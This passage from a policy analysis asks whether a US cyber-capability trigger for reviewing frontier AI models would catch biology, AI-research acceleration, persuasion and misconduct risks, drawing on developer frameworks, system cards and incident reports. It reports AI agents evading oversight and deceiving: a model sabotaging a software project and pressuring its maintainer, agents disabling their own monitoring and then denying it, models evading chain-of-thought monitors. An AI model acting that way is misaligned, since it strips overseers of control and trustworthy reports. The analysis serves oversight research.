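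Assuming a normal distribution is riskier. Under that assumption, the more extreme the scores, the less often they coincide in two subjects. If the thresholds for the trigger and the danger are both set at the top 1% instead of the top 10%, the share of dangerous models caught falls from 47% to about a quarter. A regime that looks for rare and exceptional models is working at these extremes. The actual share could be higher, because a breakthrough in training might lift all of one model's abilities at once, as may have happened with Mythos. Extreme scores would then coincide more often than the normal distribution predicts.

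The calculation also treats the cutoff as a share of the year's models, whereas the NSA's threshold is presumably a fixed level of skill. A model that falls below the threshold this spring may therefore have a successor that meets it in the autumn. That limits how long a gap lasts, but anyone seeking help with a pathogen could use the earlier model in the meantime.

A regulator who wanted to catch more of the models that are strongest in biology could add a biology trigger, also set at the top tenth, instead of lowering the hacking threshold. At a correlation of 0.7, the two groups overlap by almost five models, so the two triggers together cover about 15 models out of 100. That is half as many as the wider hacking trigger covers, and it includes all of the top ten in each domain. But someone would have to run a biology test on all 100 models, and the cheap biology tests measure only what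 a model knows, which is just part of what makes it dangerous.

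## Developers' reports: which risks are tested and guarded against

Large AI developers publish two kinds of documents about dangerous capabilities. A safety framework states in advance which risk domains the company monitors, how capable a model must be to require extra precautions, and roughly what those precautions are. A system card, published with a new model, reports what the company tested and which safeguards it added. Both are self-reported and need careful reading, but they are the fullest public record of which risks developers test for and guard against.

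### Three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) watch overlapping but different sets of dangers.

| Risk domain | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Two thresholds, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattack | None | Two thresholds | One threshold |
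| Loss of control | One threshold | Under research, no threshold | One threshold |
| AI-accelerated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| Persuasion | None | None since April 2025 | One threshold, marked exploratory |

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) do not include hacking, even though an Anthropic model set off Washington's alarm about it. The company does restrict hacking in practice, as its handling of Mythos Preview showed. It says the policy is not meant to be comprehensive and focuses on the worst outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Presumably it doubts that a cyberattack would be that severe.

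A model reaches Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic then applies a package called ASL-3: classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace an expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic then extends the same protections to more kinds of use and advises policymakers on how to detect the most likely threats.

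The threshold for AI research is met if either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled or is expected to double, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If bigger computers and better methods together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, they bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a doubled year. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for trouble, and pursue ambitious security projects.

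These are plans more than promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to meeting that industry-wide standard alone.

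OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories and gives each two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. When the framework came out, more than a year before the June order, a critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that only the cyber category triggered certain safeguards.

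Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for each threshold, using a scale from the think tank RAND on which higher levels keep out thieves with more resources. Biology, hacking and manipulation all get level 2+, for different reasons. Defenses against biological weapons are hard to build, so a stolen model could do great damage, but the amateurs who would gain most from it probably couldn't steal it. States might well try to steal a good hacking model, but defenders can automate too. Manipulation works slowly, and society has some means of resisting it. Models that speed up AI research get the highest levels, starting at 3 and rising to 4 once a model can do the work of any team at Google that improves AI.

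Google also differs from the NSA in how it decides what to test. Before it first releases a new frontier model to the public, it assesses the model in every domain on its list. For later versions, it looks at signs such as the model's size and scores on general benchmarks, and repeats the assessment if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. In the terms used for laws, this is a general-capability trigger with a wide scope.

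OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for biologists by giving GPT-5.5 further training in the life sciences. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and found it better than the ordinary GPT-5.5 at useful biological work. It described the model's abilities outside biology as comparable, so a hacking test would barely distinguish the two.

### How persuasion dropped out

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, also tracked persuasion. A model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*).

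A risk has to meet all five criteria, The Decoder reported at the time. It must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion does not clearly meet several of these, because its effects usually build up slowly and it is hard to say how many votes or beliefs amount to a severe harm. Risks that met only some of the criteria could go into a second group for research, which included autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance in tests, but persuasion was in neither group.

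Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing. He conceded that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society as a whole, but he did not think this excused the developer. He also put the question to o3, then one of OpenAI's best models. Its response described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended keeping persuasion at least as a research category.

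When a company drops a domain, it also drops the threshold, so no score in that domain can delay a release or oblige the company to add a safeguard. OpenAI may still study persuasion and ban some uses of it. But it no longer has a reason under its framework to run the same test on each new model and publish the result, so outsiders can't track how the risk changes from one model to the next. The measurability criterion also makes it harder for the domain to return, since people are less likely to build a good measure of something that no rule requires them to measure.

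Google faced the same uncertainty but added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. It calls research on severe manipulation "nascent" and warns that its threshold may change substantially. A provisional threshold keeps the danger under observation with little effort, but it may turn out to mean very little.

European rules may have brought some of the missing work back. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. A developer that follows the Code has to assess harmful manipulation whether or not its own framework does. OpenAI says in the new document that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. A company's best-known framework therefore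 doesn't cover everything it has to test.

### What the frameworks commit anyone to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess which practices each company had committed to. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

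Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unforeseen risks. They worked from set categories, typically mass-casualty weapons and hacking, and described no process for noticing dangers outside them. Companies, like governments, thus tend to settle on a few domains, though their lists are longer than the US government's. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, most offered research directions instead of safeguards.

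Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They don't treat every change as a retreat, but without recorded reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision was sensible or merely convenient. OpenAI, however, gave a reason for dropping persuasion.

The low scores should be discounted somewhat. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and based their criteria on a standard that one of them had helped write. They graded whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and a company can test more than it promises to. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks. The study is better evidence of how little the documents bind companies than of how much work the companies do.

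### From biology to hacking

Biological risk triggered the strongest safeguards in 2025. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. In July, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to an agent that could use a computer for ChatGPT customers.

The design behind ASL-3 was more general than its purpose. In plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company described safeguards aimed particularly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They had four layers:

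- access rules that could relax the safeguards for vetted partners;
- classifiers that check requests and answers as the model produces them;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a better model;
- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

Nothing in that structure is specific to pathogens. A company that wants to use it to catch hacking needs new training data for the classifiers and a different way to vet partners, but can keep most of the rest.

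The attention to hacking grew before Mythos. In December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might pose a High risk, and was setting up an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that by 5 May 2026, four weeks before the executive order, the company was treating even a model from its fast Instant line as High in both hacking and biology.

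Restricted access then became common. OpenAI first released the GPT-5.6 models, rated High in both domains, to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told officials who they were. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met that threshold, as reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model rated Critical, and for a time even the company's own staff had only restricted access to it.

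Biology kept its safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after the June order, with classifiers that sent a wide range of biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the result "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also describes limits on requests that would help build rival frontier models. According to the card, users could see the interventions for hacking, biology and chemistry, but at first they could not see when the limits on frontier model requests applied.

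On 1 September, Anthropic again released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The version for general use has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, while selected users get a freer version. This approach began as a response to Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but it now restricts biological uses too.

### Safeguards that serve several domains

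The earlier incentive model predicted that rewarding cyber work would reduce effort on biology where the two compete for time or staff, and increase it where they share tools. The effect on biology therefore depends partly on which safeguards the two share. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI policy research institute GovAI, sorts current safeguards against mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks into five kinds. Two change the model itself, by filtering its training data and by later training it to refuse harmful requests. Two control its use, through monitoring and access rules. The fifth is testing before release, which informs the choice of the others.

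The five measures probably differ in how far work on one domain helps another. Data filters help least, since removing virology papers does nothing to prevent hacking. Tests for dangerous abilities carry over almost as little, because a network of target computers can't be used to test a model's knowledge of virology. Refusal training carries over better, particularly when it teaches a model to resist tricks that work for any forbidden subject. Monitoring uses most of the same systems across domains. Access rules can share identity checks, but a hospital security engineer who qualifies for unrestricted answers about hacking has no obvious claim to them about viruses.

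### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released one flagship model shortly before the June order and another three months after it. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. Counting the items listed in these cards is a crude measure, because a test that takes an afternoon counts as much as one that takes a month. The count below covers the summaries, the work on alignment and the safeguards, but not the chapters that report tests of dangerous abilities. It can therefore show a change in emphasis and protection, but not whether OpenAI ran fewer biology tests.

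In the introduction to the April card, OpenAI reported targeted red-teaming for "advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities". The September card opens with the seven points OpenAI considers most important about the launch, none of which mentions biology or chemistry. The first is about hacking. Five of the seven, including that one, deal at least partly with the model misbehaving or with the difficulty of detecting it.

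OpenAI's alignment tests grew from four kinds in April to about six in the September card, depending on how one divides them. The April list had four: conversations resembling ordinary use of ChatGPT, replayed coding work from inside the company, and two sets of tests on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. One set tested whether monitors can tell from that reasoning what a model is doing, and the other tested whether the model can control what it writes there. The September additions include tests that tempt a model to break rules, a search for reasoning about how graders will judge it, and tests in which the model is told to evade the monitors. The replayed work now covered more than 54,000 tasks, on which Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship.

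The jailbreak tests still cover biology. OpenAI assembled hostile prompts on biology, violence and hacking, and generated half of them with an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training. It reports high refusal rates throughout. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

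The outside help is harder to compare. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5, mostly from using it for real work. For Astra, OpenAI had outside testers try jailbreaks and worked with the company Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. An attacker can use prompt injection for almost any purpose, so those tests do not belong to a single domain.

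The safeguards in the September card give the clearest result. Sorting them takes some judgment, but none of the eight serves hacking alone.

| Safeguard for Astra | Hacking | Biology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and tighter access to saved copies of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter isolation during training and testing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitoring of all tool use inside the company, with staff who can stop a task | Yes | No | Yes |
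| Alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use | No | No | Yes |
| A restricted first period of internal use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitoring for misaligned behavior when customers' models use tools | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training against jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stricter refusals for users flagged as high risk | Yes | Yes | No |

Seven of the eight safeguards help against hacking, six against loss of control and three against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened several of them because of the Critical cyber rating, which also improved protection in other domains, mainly against loss of control. The company also uses classifiers in production, but the table omits them because they were switched off for the card's jailbreak tests.

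By November, OpenAI was describing its safeguards by stage of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* has headings for containing models during research, testing and monitoring them inside the company, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. A company that organizes its work this way is likely to share more of that work across risk domains.

Shared safeguards still use resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A company could otherwise use that computing power for biology tests, though it could equally use it to serve customers. The monitoring may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to.

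On this evidence, work against loss of control grew between April and September. Protection against biological misuse did not weaken and probably improved a little because of the jailbreak training and the security of the weights. The summary no longer covers biology, but that may only mean there was less news about it.

### Other reasons for the change

The order may be one cause, but it is probably not the main one. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that a Critical model would need safeguards during development. Once Astra reached that level, the company's existing framework called for most of what OpenAI did. OpenAI also linked its stricter controls on training and testing to the July break-in at Hugging Face. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. No new version appears to have come out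 since.

The timing doesn't favor the order as the explanation either. The White House showed companies its finished framework only a month before the Astra card, and Google's framework came out in April, before the order. Anthropic's latest version took effect five weeks after the order and still has no threshold for hacking, which is mild evidence that the order has not shifted written frameworks toward hacking. Moonshot, whose open models are outside the American framework, also gave hacking careful attention in October. A simpler explanation is that models got much better at hacking and developers noticed.

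OpenAI's organization may have changed as well. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, a drop in the quality of biology testing this autumn could be due to the reorganization rather than to Washington.

Even a full count of tests would be hard to interpret. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum on them, so a shorter list can mean that models have improved. Anthropic now puts part of its analysis into separate risk reports every three to six months, which it may redact. Government testers publish little. The cards are also long. The one for Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, by Mowshowitz's count, and most of the additions from one model to the next concern whatever worried the company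 at the time.

A better comparison would follow each company over several releases, include developers that the order exempts, and measure the staff time and computing power spent on each domain. Companies seldom publish those figures, and neither SB 53 nor the order requires them to.

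## Cases outside the cyber test: biology, AI research, persuasion and conduct

Developers' documents show which risks companies work on, but not what a hacking test would have caught. To judge that, we can ask the same two questions about particular models and findings from 2025 and 2026. Would a cyber trigger have picked out the model? If examiners had then tested it only for hacking, would they have found the risk?

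The first answer depends on a secret threshold. A reasonable guess is that it sits near the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, since Sacks gave Mythos as his example of a step-change that deserves review. If the NSA chose a much lower threshold, the test would catch some of the models counted here as missed.

The trigger works for hacking itself. It would have picked out Mythos Preview, and the examiners would have found what worried officials in Washington. It would also have picked out the model's successor, which had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Designation also has a practical use, because the White House order asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, which few of them could arrange alone.

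### Novices in a laboratory

Most biology benchmarks test what a model knows, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps a beginner do laboratory work.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups did tasks that modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

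Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% range for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

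The partial results lean toward the AI group. About 69% of that group kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, though the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

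AI in mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little. The trial does not show how much a trained team would gain, or what the models of late 2026 can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, the first to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic did so in May 2025 because of concern about biology, eleven months before the hacking alarm. A cyber trigger would almost certainly have missed Opus 4, since even the much later Opus 4.6 failed at nearly every Firefox exploit. The trial suggests that missing Opus 4 would have done little harm, but Anthropic had to decide on safeguards before anyone had run the trial.

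A study like this would also be hard to fit into a federal review. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours of work in total. The sessions took eight weeks, but the order allows only up to 30 days, and the results came out six months after the laboratory work ended. Even with a wider scope, examiners would have to rely on quicker tests, which may overstate what a beginner can do.

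### Above one weapons threshold, below the other

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's best models were strong at both hacking and biology. The company treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached its lower weapons threshold, which covers known weapons, but not the higher one, which covers new weapons. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the higher threshold. The company had made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

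In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

A cyber trigger would very probably have picked out all three models. Anthropic had called Mythos 5.1 its strongest model at hacking, and Opus 5.5 matched or beat it on every hacking test in Opus 5.5's system card. But officials could not have learned from a cyber-only examination whether a model had crossed the higher weapons threshold, and the precautions depend on that. They might even have drawn the wrong conclusion about Opus 5.5, since it equaled or improved on its predecessor at hacking while keeping old weaknesses in biology.

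### A company that speeds up

The risk from AI-accelerated research builds up across a whole company, so it may not be traceable to any single model. The closest outside look at this risk so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

Its researchers had access to internal data for about 11 weeks. They examined computing power, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from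 AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without that help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

The estimate is rough. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives about 1.3 to 3, which may come from a different calculation. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

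In August Anthropic reported an acceleration below the doubling that would meet its threshold for risk from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The gap between that and a doubling is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

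Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In late September, the Opus 5.5 card said internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. On 26 October, the company warned prospective shareholders that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, the Mythos 5.2 card said the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, an amended filing said the company had met it, given its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

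Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, so members of the public had to read a document written for investors to learn that a leading developer had reached one of its main safety thresholds.

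The cyber trigger would have covered Mythos 5 and its successors, so officials would at least have been in contact with the right company. But testing those models for hacking would not have revealed the acceleration in AI research. To assess that, METR needed staffing records, surveys and results from several generations of models, while the order gives officials access to one model at a time.

AI research is a partial exception, because the cyber test could give some evidence about its pace. Hacking ability goes closely with skill at software engineering, which is a large part of AI research. If the NSA ran the same benchmark on every new model for a few years, scores that rose faster over time would suggest that AI progress had sped up. But the change would appear only after the research behind it was finished, and the scores could not show whether it came from AI assistance, more staff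 or bigger computers.

### Open and covert persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest case that the cyber test misses. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far opinion moved, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

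| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. No one in the first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

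The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

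These effects faded. Among people contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to an undetectable level. The effect on a new decision about donating had disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants were also paid to sit through conversations averaging 14 minutes, which most voters would not do unpaid.

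A second experiment gives more reason for calm about the fear that an assistant could covertly change its users' views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models persuaded people when instructed to argue a side, but that ordinary informational chat had no detectable effect.

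The two sets of results are reasonably consistent if persuasion depends on concentrated argument. A chatbot that hides its slant has to wait for the subject to come up and can't argue too hard without revealing its aim. On this evidence, open advocacy that costs almost nothing per conversation is a bigger worry than a secretly slanted assistant, although evidence from one policy over eight weeks can't rule out slower effects.

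The AI in the fundraising experiment was Claude Opus 4.6, which had also been the most consistent performer in the earlier experiments but failed at nearly every Firefox exploit. It would have fallen below a cyber threshold set near Mythos Preview's level, and the older ChatGPT-4o, another of the persuaders, would have fallen even further below. No hacking test would have detected the ability to persuade, because it consists of writing many relevant sentences quickly.

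It is less clear how much this miss matters, since nobody has established what level of persuasion is dangerous. The trigger would also work better for organized influence campaigns, which require a model to plan and run an operation over many steps. In Anthropic's tests of this ability, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The models best suited to running a campaign are therefore also among the company's best at hacking, although models that are much worse at hacking can win an argument.

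### What a model chooses to do

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in in July and that by mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June.

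In a similar case in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A cyber trigger is of some use against this kind of misconduct because it selects the models with enough hacking skill to break into a company. It would have selected Mythos 5. It may not have selected every one of the OpenAI agents, but a model that gets into another company's computers is a plausible candidate.

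A test of hacking ability, however, measures how often a model succeeds when told to attack, so an obedient model and a reckless one can get the same score. The British institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes a failure of conduct in a model whose skill was not in doubt. The institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful.

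Rare misconduct is particularly easy to miss. If a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, an examiner who runs 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of seeing it. If customers and staff give the model a million tasks a day, the misconduct will occur about 100 times a day.

But the British case was discovered during a cyber test, run with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. A cyber-only examination can therefore reveal bad conduct by accident if examiners review the model's actions as well as its score, but they can't rely on this. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

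Other misconduct needs no hacking skill. In October OpenAI described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The models in PropensityBench also needed no special ability to pick the forbidden tool.

Experts have responded by studying how these systems behave. METR investigated how the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved, reasoned and worked together. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of the disclosure of incidents, not a higher score on a capability test.

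### Before release and out of reach

Some models fall outside the order because of when or where people use them, regardless of their abilities. Even if a developer asks for an early designation, government access still starts 30 days before the planned release. If a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research and releases it in July, officials may first see it in June, after the company has used it for five months.

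Some of the risks are greatest during those months. In its policy, Anthropic expects the danger from misaligned models to come first from those in heavy use inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. It also describes a review before a model goes into internal use. The acceleration that METR measured also came from internal use. A test shortly before launch, whether for cyber, biology or any other risk, can't prevent harm that a model has already done in-house.

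Foreign models with downloadable weights are a different problem. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated a longer gap in hacking. A model like Kimi could eventually cross the NSA's threshold, but the framework exempts it, and a Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer.

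Officials don't need the developer's permission to test an open model, since they can download it and test it for whatever they like. But if they find a danger, they can't recall the weights, and anyone who has them can remove the model's refusals and run it without monitoring. An open model a few months behind the leaders may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed model protected by classifiers.

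Testing the leading closed models still helps, because it shows defenders roughly what freely available models will be able to do half a year later. The order provides that warning for hacking, but defenders would get it for biology only if someone tested the leading models for that too.

The answers below assume a threshold near Mythos Preview's level.

| Case | Would a cyber trigger have picked out the model? | Would a cyber-only examination have found the risk? |
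|---|---|---|
| Hacking by Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Possible weapons help from Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Almost certainly not | No |
| Biology in Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Very probably | No |
| Faster AI research at Anthropic | Yes for its best models, but the risk is a trend across models | No, apart from a late hint in a series of scores |
| Persuasion by Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably not | No |
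| Mythos 5's conduct in the British test | Yes | Only by accident |
| Break-ins by OpenAI's agents | Uncertain, but likely for the most skilled | The skill, but not the inclination to use it |
| A model in internal use only | Only if the developer asks | Hacking ability only, and perhaps months late |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open Chinese model | No, because the framework exempts it | Hacking ability only, and after release |

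## The historical case: chemical and biological weapons under separate treaties

In the late 1960s, diplomats had to decide whether to negotiate a single ban on chemical and biological weapons or start with biological weapons, where agreement would be easier. They started with biological weapons, and the resulting treaty is now more than fifty years old. The case is relevant to AI rules because it shows what happened to the dangers that the first agreement left for later.

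A chemical weapon poisons people with a substance such as chlorine, mustard gas or the nerve agent sarin. A biological weapon infects them with a living organism or a virus, such as anthrax bacteria or smallpox.

### How one subject became two

At first, a single treaty covered both chemical and biological weapons. After gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, governments signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925, which bans the use of poisonous gases in war. It also bans "bacteriological methods of warfare", which Poland's delegation proposed adding although hardly anyone had yet tried them.

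The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons. Governments could still develop and stockpile them, and many reserved the right to answer an attack in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use them first. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had large chemical arsenals and biological weapons programs.

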